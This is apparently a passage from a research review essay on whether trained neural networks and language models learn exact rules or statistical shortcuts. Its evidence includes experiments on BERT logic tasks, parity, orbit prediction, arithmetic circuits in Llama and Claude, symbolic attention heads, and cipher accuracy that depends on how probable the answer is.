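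In the essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) objected that many methods belong to neither family, so the failures of logical AI were never a reason to expect neural networks to succeed. He was writing about the choice between research programmes, but people can make the same mistake about a single trained network. The modular addition network neither finds similar training pairs nor manipulates digits, so evidence that a network isn't doing one of these things isn't evidence that it is doing the other.

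## Whether gradient descent finds the rule or a shortcut

The modular addition network learned the rule behind its training data. Other networks learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the training distribution but isn't the rule. To find out which one a network has learned, researchers train it on a task whose rule they already know, then test it on inputs from a different distribution. The rule still gives right answers on those inputs, but a shortcut usually doesn't.

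### A logic task that BERT could solve but didn't learn

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set up such a test for deductive inference. Each problem lists some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a statement to judge true or false. For example, suppose Alice is kind and happy. The rules say that if she is kind and happy, she is calm, and if she is calm, she is patient. The statement "Alice is patient" is then true, and the proof takes two steps. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and need up to six steps. General knowledge doesn't help, because the wording follows a fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter.

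Forward chaining solves every problem of this kind. One applies each rule whose conditions are already established, adds its conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, an early transformer language model, has enough capacity to do this:

For BERT with n layers, there is a setting of the weights that solves every problem that needs at most n − 2 steps.

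In their construction, the first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and the question, and each later layer carries out one round of chaining. When they built this network, it scored 100% on problems of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT in the normal way, on problems generated by two methods. The "rules-first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The "labels-first" method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the class, and each dataset had 560,000 problems. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy by proof length.

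| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

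BERT did almost perfectly on new problems from the method it had trained on, and much worse on problems from the other method. Training on both didn't fix this. A small change to the labels-first method still brought accuracy on six-step problems back down to 55%. The correct procedure is the same for every row of the table, so BERT can't have been following it.

### Clues to the answer

Zhang and colleagues blame statistical features, their term for properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. An extra rule can never undo a proof, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. This correlation follows from how proof works, so better data collection wouldn't remove it. But its exact shape depends on how the problems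 were generated, so a network that relies on it will make errors when they are generated differently.

To check that BERT used this clue, they built a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which "true" and "false" were equally common for any given number of rules up to 80. The BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% on six-step problems in the original test set but 88.3% on those in the balanced one. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

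Balancing every clue at once soon becomes impractical. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". If we also restrict the average length of the facts and rules to a narrow range, 97.5% do. Balancing that group means discarding "true" problems until they match the 2.5% that are "false". This leaves only 5% of the group, so one has to generate 20 times as many problems. If we also fix the number of rules, 99.1% are "true" and one has to generate 56 times as many. Other clues may be too complicated for anyone to identify.

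This argument covers only one way of removing clues, generating problems at random and discarding some. BERT may also have learned more than clues, since after rules-first training it still got 96% of three-step labels-first problems right. That accuracy looks more like the result of an approximate procedure, which gets less reliable as proofs get longer, than of guessing from the number of rules.

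### Rare cases that decide between rules

More data may not fix BERT's failure, even if it covers every kind of problem. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) proved that such data can be insufficient even for very simple rules. They contrast statistical learning, which aims for a low average error on some distribution, with exact learning, which requires the right answer on every input.

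One of their examples compares two 20-digit binary numbers. The rule is either "the left number is larger" or "the left number is at least as large". These rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair in 1,048,576. Their theorem implies that with fewer than about 524,000 random examples, any learning method will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time. A network that learned the wrong rule would still be right on 99.9999% of random test pairs, so an ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

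Carefully chosen examples are far more efficient. György and colleagues proved that for any rule of this type, which a single threshold gate can compute, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough, where d is the number of input digits. Here that means 82 examples instead of half a million. The proof applies to a learner that puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The researchers expect a network with hidden layers to do badly with so few. So examples are useful when they cover the cases on which the rule and its rivals disagree, and which cases are enough depends on the learner.

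Minimizing the loss can also move a network away from an exact rule. György and colleagues describe a 2023 finding by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who started a transformer from weights that solved a logic task perfectly. Further training on examples of that task could destroy the solution. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. A loss that only counted errors would not have changed them, but gradient descent can't train a network with that loss because it has no useful slope.

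### Exact and brittle shortcuts

Some ways of skipping steps are valid. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states that move from state to state as they read symbols. A light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off. If each 1 flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone, its final state tells you whether the number of ones in the string is odd, which is called the string's parity.

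The obvious way to track the state is to read one symbol at a time, so a string of 100 symbols takes 100 steps. A transformer normally has far fewer layers than that. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it gets every state right with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the string.

They proved that such shortcuts always exist. A shortcut combines instructions before applying them. Two flips in a row amount to doing nothing, and a flip followed by nothing amounts to a flip. Combining neighbours in pairs turns 100 instructions into 50, then 25, and after seven rounds only one is left. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the string. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the small network that follows checks whether the total is odd.

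Gradient descent found accurate solutions too. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on each. The networks had seen at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorisation alone can't explain their accuracy. But training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

The parity networks were also brittle. They had trained on strings that were half ones on average, and their accuracy fell as that proportion changed. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks counted the ones and then, in effect, looked up whether the count was odd. A random string of 100 bits has more than 70 ones only about 16 times in a million, so a network would have had almost no chance to learn which of those counts were odd. Accuracy was indeed lower for counts that were rare in training.

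On this account, the network's method is correct except for the last step. Adding up the ones works for any string, but the lookup that follows covers only totals that appeared in training. An exact shortcut that is only partly learned can therefore be unreliable, as the word "shortcut" usually implies.

### Writing out the steps

Liu and colleagues fixed the parity networks by having them output the state after every symbol and by biasing attention toward recent positions. These networks kept perfect accuracy when the proportion of ones changed and when the strings were longer than any in training. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, did too.

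The written steps help because the network needs only the previous state and the current bit to compute the next state. The next state is their XOR, which has just four cases, and training covers all four many times. A string with 90 ones contains no new cases for this network, whereas a network that counts the ones may never have been trained on a total of 90. Intermediate steps can therefore turn a problem with poor data coverage into one with complete coverage.

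Later work applied the idea to problems closer to Zhang's. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) trained transformers to write out their reasoning and then decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Accuracy stayed near-perfect on formulas drawn from different distributions with the same number of variables. One dataset contained pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differed in only one token, though each formula had at least 16 tokens per variable. Such pairs offer very few statistical clues to the answer, and one can build them without discarding millions of random problems.

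*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies training that rewards only the final answer and leaves the network to discover useful steps itself. Transformers trained on problems that needed at most four steps generalised to problems that needed up to 11. The theory behind this result requires the training data to include enough problems that take few steps.

These experiments weaken the pessimistic reading of Zhang and colleagues' result, that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. They don't overturn the result, because BERT had to answer in one pass, without writing out steps. The newer studies also changed the task and the training, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the written steps.

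### Parity without the steps

Parity is much harder to learn if the network sees only the final answer and most of the bits are irrelevant. Suppose the answer depends on three bits out of 50. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a partly correct set predicts the answer no better than an entirely wrong one. Even with two of the right bits, predictions would be right only half the time, because the third bit flips the answer in half of all strings.

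Many kinds of network can learn such tasks by gradient descent, even though gradient descent relies on gradual improvement and the tasks seem to offer none. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits, on 15 network designs with various losses, batch sizes and starting weights. Every combination they tested succeeded in at least a fifth of runs for some learning rate, within 100,000 steps. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply.

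None of a million training runs found the right bits early, as some should have if training were a random search. How long a run took depended mostly on its starting weights, not on which examples it was trained on.

Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient contains a faint signal from the beginning. Consider five bits written as +1 or −1, of which only the first two matter, so that the label is their product. A hidden unit starts with all its weights at 1. Its output is the sum of the bits if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the first update is:

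change in weight i = learning rate × average of (label × bit i, counted only when the sum is positive)

If bit i is the first bit, multiplying it by the label cancels it and leaves the second bit. A positive sum means most bits are +1, so the second bit tends to be +1, and the average is +0.1875. If bit i is irrelevant, the product involves three bits, which are less closely tied to the majority, and the average is −0.0625. The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three. As with XOR, this depends on the unit doing more than adding its inputs.

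The signal gets much weaker on bigger problems. With four relevant bits, doubling the length of the string multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the signal by about eight. Parity over all the bits of a long string would require far more examples than any realistic training run could use.

Training length matters because a network can make most of its progress before its error falls noticeably. For a simplified network with three or more relevant bits, Barak and colleagues proved that nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49%. During that time, the weights on the relevant bits grow steadily. Someone who stopped training then would wrongly conclude that the network could not learn the rule.

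Regularisation matters when data are limited. When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of examples and added weight decay, the networks first memorised the set and only later found the relevant bits, much as the modular addition network did. Barak and colleagues also showed that a fixed measure of similarity would need more features than these networks have weights to fit all such parities, so a network has to learn which bits to compare.

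### Orbits without forces

In physics, a network can make excellent predictions without learning the law that an experimenter has in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in systems it had never seen.

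The simulations obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. To test whether the transformer had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if its internal representations had been organised around Newton's mechanics. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, and didn't include distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

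Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. The network had kept the information about the board that it needed for its original training task and lost some of the rest.

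But predicting a planet's position doesn't require forces. Kepler's older law, that orbits are ellipses with the sun at one focus, is also a rule, and it is enough to continue the curve of an orbit. Vafa and colleagues showed that the transformer wasn't organised around Newton's law. That leaves open whether it had found a different regularity.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Kepler to Newton* with a simplified version of the task. They first found a problem with the input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the transformer had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud in its representations. Liu's team used the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that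 small errors wouldn't build up.

They then varied how many past positions the transformer received. With 100, weighted sums of its internal activity gave the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. The same type of network therefore encoded either Kepler's description (the ellipse) or Newton's (the force) more accurately, depending on the number of past positions.

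A little physics makes this less surprising. When the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict the next position accurately, a network that sees only the last two must work out something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This restriction therefore leaves almost no alternative to the Newtonian method. The transformers that saw more positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour the Keplerian method.

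The two studies also used different tests. *From Kepler to Newton* shows that the restricted network represents force, but being able to read a quantity from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. The paper doesn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the original transformer failed, so we don't know whether the restricted network could apply Newton's law to a new problem.

### Six hundred attempts at a signed sum

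In September 2026, Lopes, Li and colleagues reported in *The Geometry of Logic* a failure on a much simpler task, working out sums such as 12 + 3 − 5. They first set the weights of a tiny transformer by hand, which gave a solution that makes no errors. At each number, the network uses attention to find the sign in front of it, and a sigmoid gate opens only if that sign is a minus. When the gate opens, the network copies the number to a separate slot for numbers to subtract.

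Next they tried to learn it, using 12 versions of the network and training procedure with 50 runs of each. They trained on numbers from 1 to 100 and tested on numbers from 2,000 to 5,000. None of the 600 trained networks learned the exact solution. With standard training, the median error was 15.5 on the training range and 5,977 on the test range. The version with the lowest median error on the training range, 1.8, had a median error of 11,916 on the test range, so fitting the training data better did not mean learning a better rule.

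A rough example shows how errors can grow like this. Changing +x to −x lowers a total by 2x. Suppose a network instead lowers the total by 101 whatever the value of x, which is right on average for whole numbers from 1 to 100. Its average error on those numbers is about 50, but when x is 3,500, its error is 6,899.

Lopes and colleagues think the main obstacle is that the numbers and the signs share the same internal space, so large numerical values overwhelm the signal that should control the gate. They designed an architecture that keeps the two apart, so that the gate receives only the signs. Its median error on the large numbers was about 40. Most of the remaining error comes from gates that don't open or close completely. A gate that is 99% open loses 1% of the number, which is 35 for 3,500.

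When trained on only ten sums, the new design had an average error below 100 on the large numbers in about 31% of runs, while the standard design never did. On 11 datasets from other tasks, including Sudoku and parity, the new design averaged 91% under distribution shift, compared with 56% for a standard transformer. Both started from ten examples per dataset and used input labels that the researchers had designed for each task.

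The 600 runs are not enough to establish the researchers' conclusion that such failures are a "structural inevitability" of standard transformers without brute-force scale. The networks stored six numbers per token and trained for 2,000 steps, while some of the sparse parity networks were allowed 100,000. Learning modular addition also took thousands of passes through the data.

The success of the new architecture is better evidence about what helps. Its designers built in an important part of the rule, that a number's size doesn't affect whether to subtract it. The network still had to learn what to do with each sign, and different runs produced opposite solutions. In some, the gate opened only after a minus sign, and in others it closed only after one.

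## What language models do inside and where they err

In these experiments, researchers chose a rule and trained a network on examples of it. A language model trains mostly on many kinds of text. Sums and arguments are a small part of that text, but the model learns to do both. Researchers have studied how by changing the model's internal activity and checking which questions it gets wrong.

### Subtraction by rough hints

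In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general method, like the column method children learn, or from memory. They studied four models with no extra training in arithmetic and focused on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. This model treats every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, so a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" has four tokens.

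To find which components matter, the researchers ran the network on one problem but replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. A component matters if this shifts the probabilities of the two answers. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry out the attention step side by side with different weights. The researchers found that a few of these heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From the middle of the network onwards, hidden units at that position raise the scores of possible answers. When the researchers held everything outside this circuit at its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance on problems it normally gets right.

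About 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Most respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond to only one of the numbers in the problem, for example when the first number is even.

Together, these units can single out the answer to 226 − 68, though none of them works it out alone. Suppose one unit favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers below 165. Only 158 fits all three.

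An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one heuristic. When the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on those problems stayed above zero because the remaining heuristics still made the right answer more likely. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

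More heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had suspected that the model makes mistakes when too few heuristics apply. Unlike these mistakes, an error in column subtraction can be traced to the step that went wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined snapshots of a Pythia model from different points in its training. The heuristics built up gradually and already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. They found no sign of a sudden switch from one method to another like the one in the modular addition networks.

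They conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. But they chose the categories of heuristic themselves, by looking for patterns a person would recognise. They also note that column methods depend on splitting numbers into digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. Anthropic researchers traced the calculation through "features", their term for patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning.

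One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate an entry in a kind of addition table, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

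Together, the two results determine the answer. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, 3 away, and 85, 7 away, so the answer is 95. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. A person adding on paper would write down the 5 and carry the 1, but the model doesn't need to carry because the estimate already accounts for the tens.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the usual method, including carrying the 1, but it had computed 95 using the same two paths. The model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, which is a different skill from adding, so its account is poor evidence of how it adds.

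Someone who holds the statistical view can call the two paths a small bag of heuristics, because the addition table is memorised and the estimate is approximate. On this reading, the estimate "the sum is near 92" is much like the unit that responds to results between 150 and 180, and the model combines several such clues to find the answer that fits best.

But the table entry for 6 and 9 works for any two numbers with those endings, whether or not the training text contained 36 + 59. The model also uses it in text that doesn't look like a sum. For example, it predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is right if one counts from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements,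 where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model predicted it would end at minute 45.

Both sides describe the circuit correctly. The last-digit path is logic-like computation in the sense this report uses, though it covers only the 100 pairs of digits, all of which are common in text. It is less clear whether the estimate works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar numbers. Tracing the circuit for one sum can't show this, so one would have to compare sums of similar size, with the same last digits, that differ in how often they appear in the training text.

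### Attention heads that track variables

Randomly chosen words are a good way to test for rules over variables. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama3-70B prompts with two complete examples of a pattern and one incomplete example. A prompt might contain "cat dog cat", "pen sun pen" and then "fig map". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "fig". If the examples followed the pattern ABB, the next word should be "map".

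The model was right 95% of the time. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which ones tend to occur together doesn't help. Psychologists used patterns of this kind in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act on the last word of each complete example. In "cat dog cat", they connect the second "cat" to the first. They mainly pass on the position of the earlier word, not the word itself, and so mark the last word as an A.
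- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They use these marks from the two complete examples to predict that the next word will also be an A.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the incomplete example, which is "fig", and raise its score.

This resembles the way a computer program looks up the value of a variable. To test whether the first two kinds of head carry roles, the researchers used pairs of prompts like "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but "cat" is an A in one and a B in the other. They copied a head's activity from the second prompt into the first. If the head carried only the word, this should make no difference, but if it carried the role, the model's prediction should shift from "fig" towards "map". A fairly small number of heads had this effect. The researchers identified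 the retrieval heads with a similar test, in which they swapped the two words of the incomplete example.

The model also depended on these heads. When the researchers removed them one by one, starting with those that had the largest effect, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the heads with the smallest effect from the same layers to get the same result.

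Earlier research had found "induction heads", which predict from word sequences within the prompt by finding a previous occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. The symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads, since the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic heads largely coincide with heads that other researchers had found to carry a summary of the task a prompt demonstrates.

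Yang and colleagues argue that these results conflict with the view that language models are stochastic parrots. They also think the results give some support to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network succeeded by developing its own symbol-like machinery. These results are the best evidence so far that ordinary language-model training can produce something like a rule over variables.

But the roles aren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why the content of an argument affects how well language models reason. The task is also very simple. A always comes first and B second in both patterns, so "the next word is an A" means the same as "copy the first word". The experiment therefore can't distinguish a variable from a position in the example. That would require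 patterns in which the same variable can appear in different places.

### When training produces such heads

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns. They found symbol abstraction heads again, but not the other two kinds. Their networks stored the two words of the incomplete example separately, then applied a pattern-dependent rotation that lined up the right word with the output. Taylor Webb co-wrote both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

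In a new study, Li and Webb recorded a network's average activity at the last word of the complete example, once for the pattern ABA and once for ABB. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activity on new prompts and counted how often the network switched to the answer that the other pattern would give, which they call the flip rate. A high flip rate means that the network represents the pattern in a way that doesn't depend on the specific words.

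| What varied | Least diverse training | Most diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Words that always play the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (100-word vocabulary) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

A network could be accurate despite a low flip rate. One network trained on about 1% of the roughly 188 million prompts possible with 100 words and two patterns. It did well on new prompts, so it hadn't just memorised the answers, yet its flip rate was only 5%. With much more training, the flip rate rose sharply. Li and Webb think such networks first use a statistical solution and only later develop a symbolic one.

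The second row of the table shows an example of a statistical solution. If "cat" is always an A during training and "dog" is always a B, a network can recognise ABA from the final "cat", without comparing words. Networks trained this way did almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but those with a 100-word vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words.

Networks with a large vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every word had kept the same role throughout training. Perhaps learning to compare two words is easier than learning the separate roles of thousands. The loss, training method and network design were the same, so only the data determined whether the network learned the shortcut or the rule.

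The network's design mattered surprisingly little. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took roughly twice as many training steps as a transformer. On a second task, completing prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall", both designs again reached 100%. These results count against the view that the transformer's structure is what makes rules possible.

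However, the test was less specific for the plain network, which has no separate activity for each word. Li and Webb therefore added the difference to its whole internal state. A flip then shows that the network has a signal for which pattern applies, but not that it assigns a role to each word. They say it is still an open question how a network without attention implements these mechanisms.

### Why the frequency of an answer matters

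A model's errors are another kind of evidence, and studying them doesn't require access to its internals. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and starts again at "a" after "z". With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding a message takes the same steps whether it is a common sentence or a string of unrelated words. A system that follows these steps should therefore be equally accurate on both, apart from the effects of factors such as length.

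A system that estimates the most probable answer may not be. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to:

how well the answer fits the message × how probable the answer was beforehand

For an exact decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. But if the decoder is imperfect, the first factor is also above zero for some wrong answers. Suppose the right answer fits the code 20 times as well as the only alternative. If the two were equally probable beforehand, the right answer has a probability of 20/21, or 95%. If the alternative was 100 times as probable beforehand, this falls to 20/120, or 17%.

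When accuracy depends on how common the answer is even though the rule stays the same, the system as a whole is not just applying the rule. Its output depends partly on familiarity, as the statistical view predicts. We can't tell from the errors whether one part of the network decodes the message exactly and another part then interferes with the result.

Favouring probable answers is sometimes right. If a letter in a handwritten note is smudged, a reader should guess the word that makes sense. But the letters in a coded message are all legible, so the probability of the answer should not influence how one decodes it.

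### From GPT-4 to a reasoning model

In 2023 the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues predicted this effect because language models train on predicting the next word. They tested it on several models and on a variety of tasks. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. The researchers call such traces of the original training "embers of autoregression". (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the ones before it.)

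An early version of o1 still had this problem, even though OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

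The same tendency appeared in three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping certain words with the ones before them. OpenAI hides the steps that o1 writes but reports how many tokens they take. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable, even when it got the answer right.

A task can be common or rare regardless of how common its answer is. For example, ciphers that shift letters by 13 are common on the internet, while ciphers that shift them by 12 are rare. Earlier models often did much worse on the rare version of a task, but o1 did about equally well on both versions of five tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder.

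One task was sorting words into alphabetical order, which is common, or reverse alphabetical order, which is rare. When all the words began with "i", so the first letter didn't help, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order. It also did better with a cipher shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the answer wasn't highly probable. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of task frequency but hadn't eliminated it.

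McCoy and colleagues suggest two causes. Like other language models, the model may favour probable text as it writes each step. It may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to a probable answer, if it considers several and chooses between them. They couldn't distinguish these explanations because they couldn't read the steps.

This version of o1 dates from September 2024, so its scores don't indicate how accurate the best current models are. But the test shows that a model's output can still depend on how probable the answer is, even when the model writes out its steps and the task has a fixed, simple procedure.

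### Newer evidence about frequency

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also used ciphers, and found that models performed differently with a shift of 3, the traditional Caesar cipher, than with other shifts. It attributes this to the web having more examples with a shift of 3. At that shift, GPT-4o did well when the hidden text was English but worse when it was nonsense words. The rule and the shift were the same in both cases, so this result fits the account based on the probability of the answer.

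Models may struggle with rare shifts partly because they don't apply a procedure they are able to carry out. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate prompts that set out a general strategy for a task, and reports that these prompts helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explain what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet. With a shift of 10, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse.

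In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure models' preferences directly. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced each string. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would give each one a probability of 1/26, or about 4%.

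For each string, they recorded the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gave each shift and the probability it gave a reference shift. With no evidence in the strings, the estimate of a model's preference is essentially the average of these numbers, adjusted slightly towards no preference. All the models clearly favoured some shifts, and the pattern of preferences differed from model to model.

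Cheng and colleagues present Bayesian inference as a useful summary of what the models do, not as a claim about how they work. A preference on meaningless strings doesn't imply mistakes on meaningful ones, because in the calculation with Bayes' rule it affects the answer only if the model reads the message imperfectly.

Rare words can also lower accuracy on questions of grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can recognise grammatical sentences when rarer words replace common ones. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of six models on yes-or-no questions fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. This is weaker evidence for the statistical view than the cipher results, because some verbs can't be made passive, and someone who knows the grammar perfectly but has hardly ever seen a particular verb may also get it wrong. *FreqBLiMP* warns against reading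 the results as purely a loss of grammatical knowledge.

The cipher results count against the claim that language models apply exact rules in these tasks. They don't show that the models lack some form of reasoning that people have, because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, expectations affect people's reasoning too.

### Written reasoning and proof checkers

The process by which a language model writes out an argument is usually random, because software draws each token according to the model's probabilities. The resulting text may still be a valid proof, because validity depends only on whether each line follows from earlier ones.

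In the earlier problem about Alice, a model that has to prove she is patient might begin with "Alice is kind and happy, so she is calm" 60% of the time and "If Alice is calm, she is patient" the other 40%. Either beginning can lead to a valid proof, so chance affects which proof the model writes but not whether it is valid.

Some of the possible next steps in a proof are mistakes. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being valid, a 10-step proof has about a 90% chance of being entirely valid, but a 100-step proof has only about a 37% chance. A model that writes long proofs must therefore be extremely reliable at each step or have some way to detect its mistakes.

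A program can check a proof exactly if the proof is written in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean. A mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean. A small program at Lean's core then accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, without estimating how plausible any step is.

A proof checker makes an unreliable model much more useful. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one in 500 attempts. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so the system never presents one as valid. We could describe the model statistically and the checker logically, and both descriptions would be right because they apply to different parts. Smolensky similarly paired intuition with the conscious use of rules, though he placed both in one network.

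The same idea would work for ciphers. Once a model has proposed an answer, a short program can encode it again and compare the result with the original coded message. This would catch every wrong answer, however probable it sounded. McCoy and colleagues similarly propose giving models components that don't make probabilistic judgements, such as a module that runs computer code.

Lean guarantees that a formal theorem follows, but not that the theorem expresses what its author meant. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the proof may be valid but fail to settle the original conjecture. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no guarantee of validity, so other people have to read it and look for gaps.

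### Ability and mechanism

If a language model proves a new theorem and Lean accepts the proof, that shows systems trained to predict text can produce long, valid arguments. The proof can't be dismissed just because the model sampled its steps from a distribution, since how an argument was written doesn't affect whether it is valid.

But we can learn little from the proof about how the model found it. A program that typed at random would also produce only valid proofs if a checker rejected the rest, but it would take far too long. With 30 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^74 strings of 50 symbols. A model that finds a proof in a few hundred attempts must have learned a lot about which steps are worth trying.

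That knowledge could be rules over variables, many narrow heuristics like those Llama3-8B combines in arithmetic, or similar proofs that the model adapts to the one it needs. The model may use all three at different points in the same proof. As with the XOR networks, good results alone can't show which it is using.

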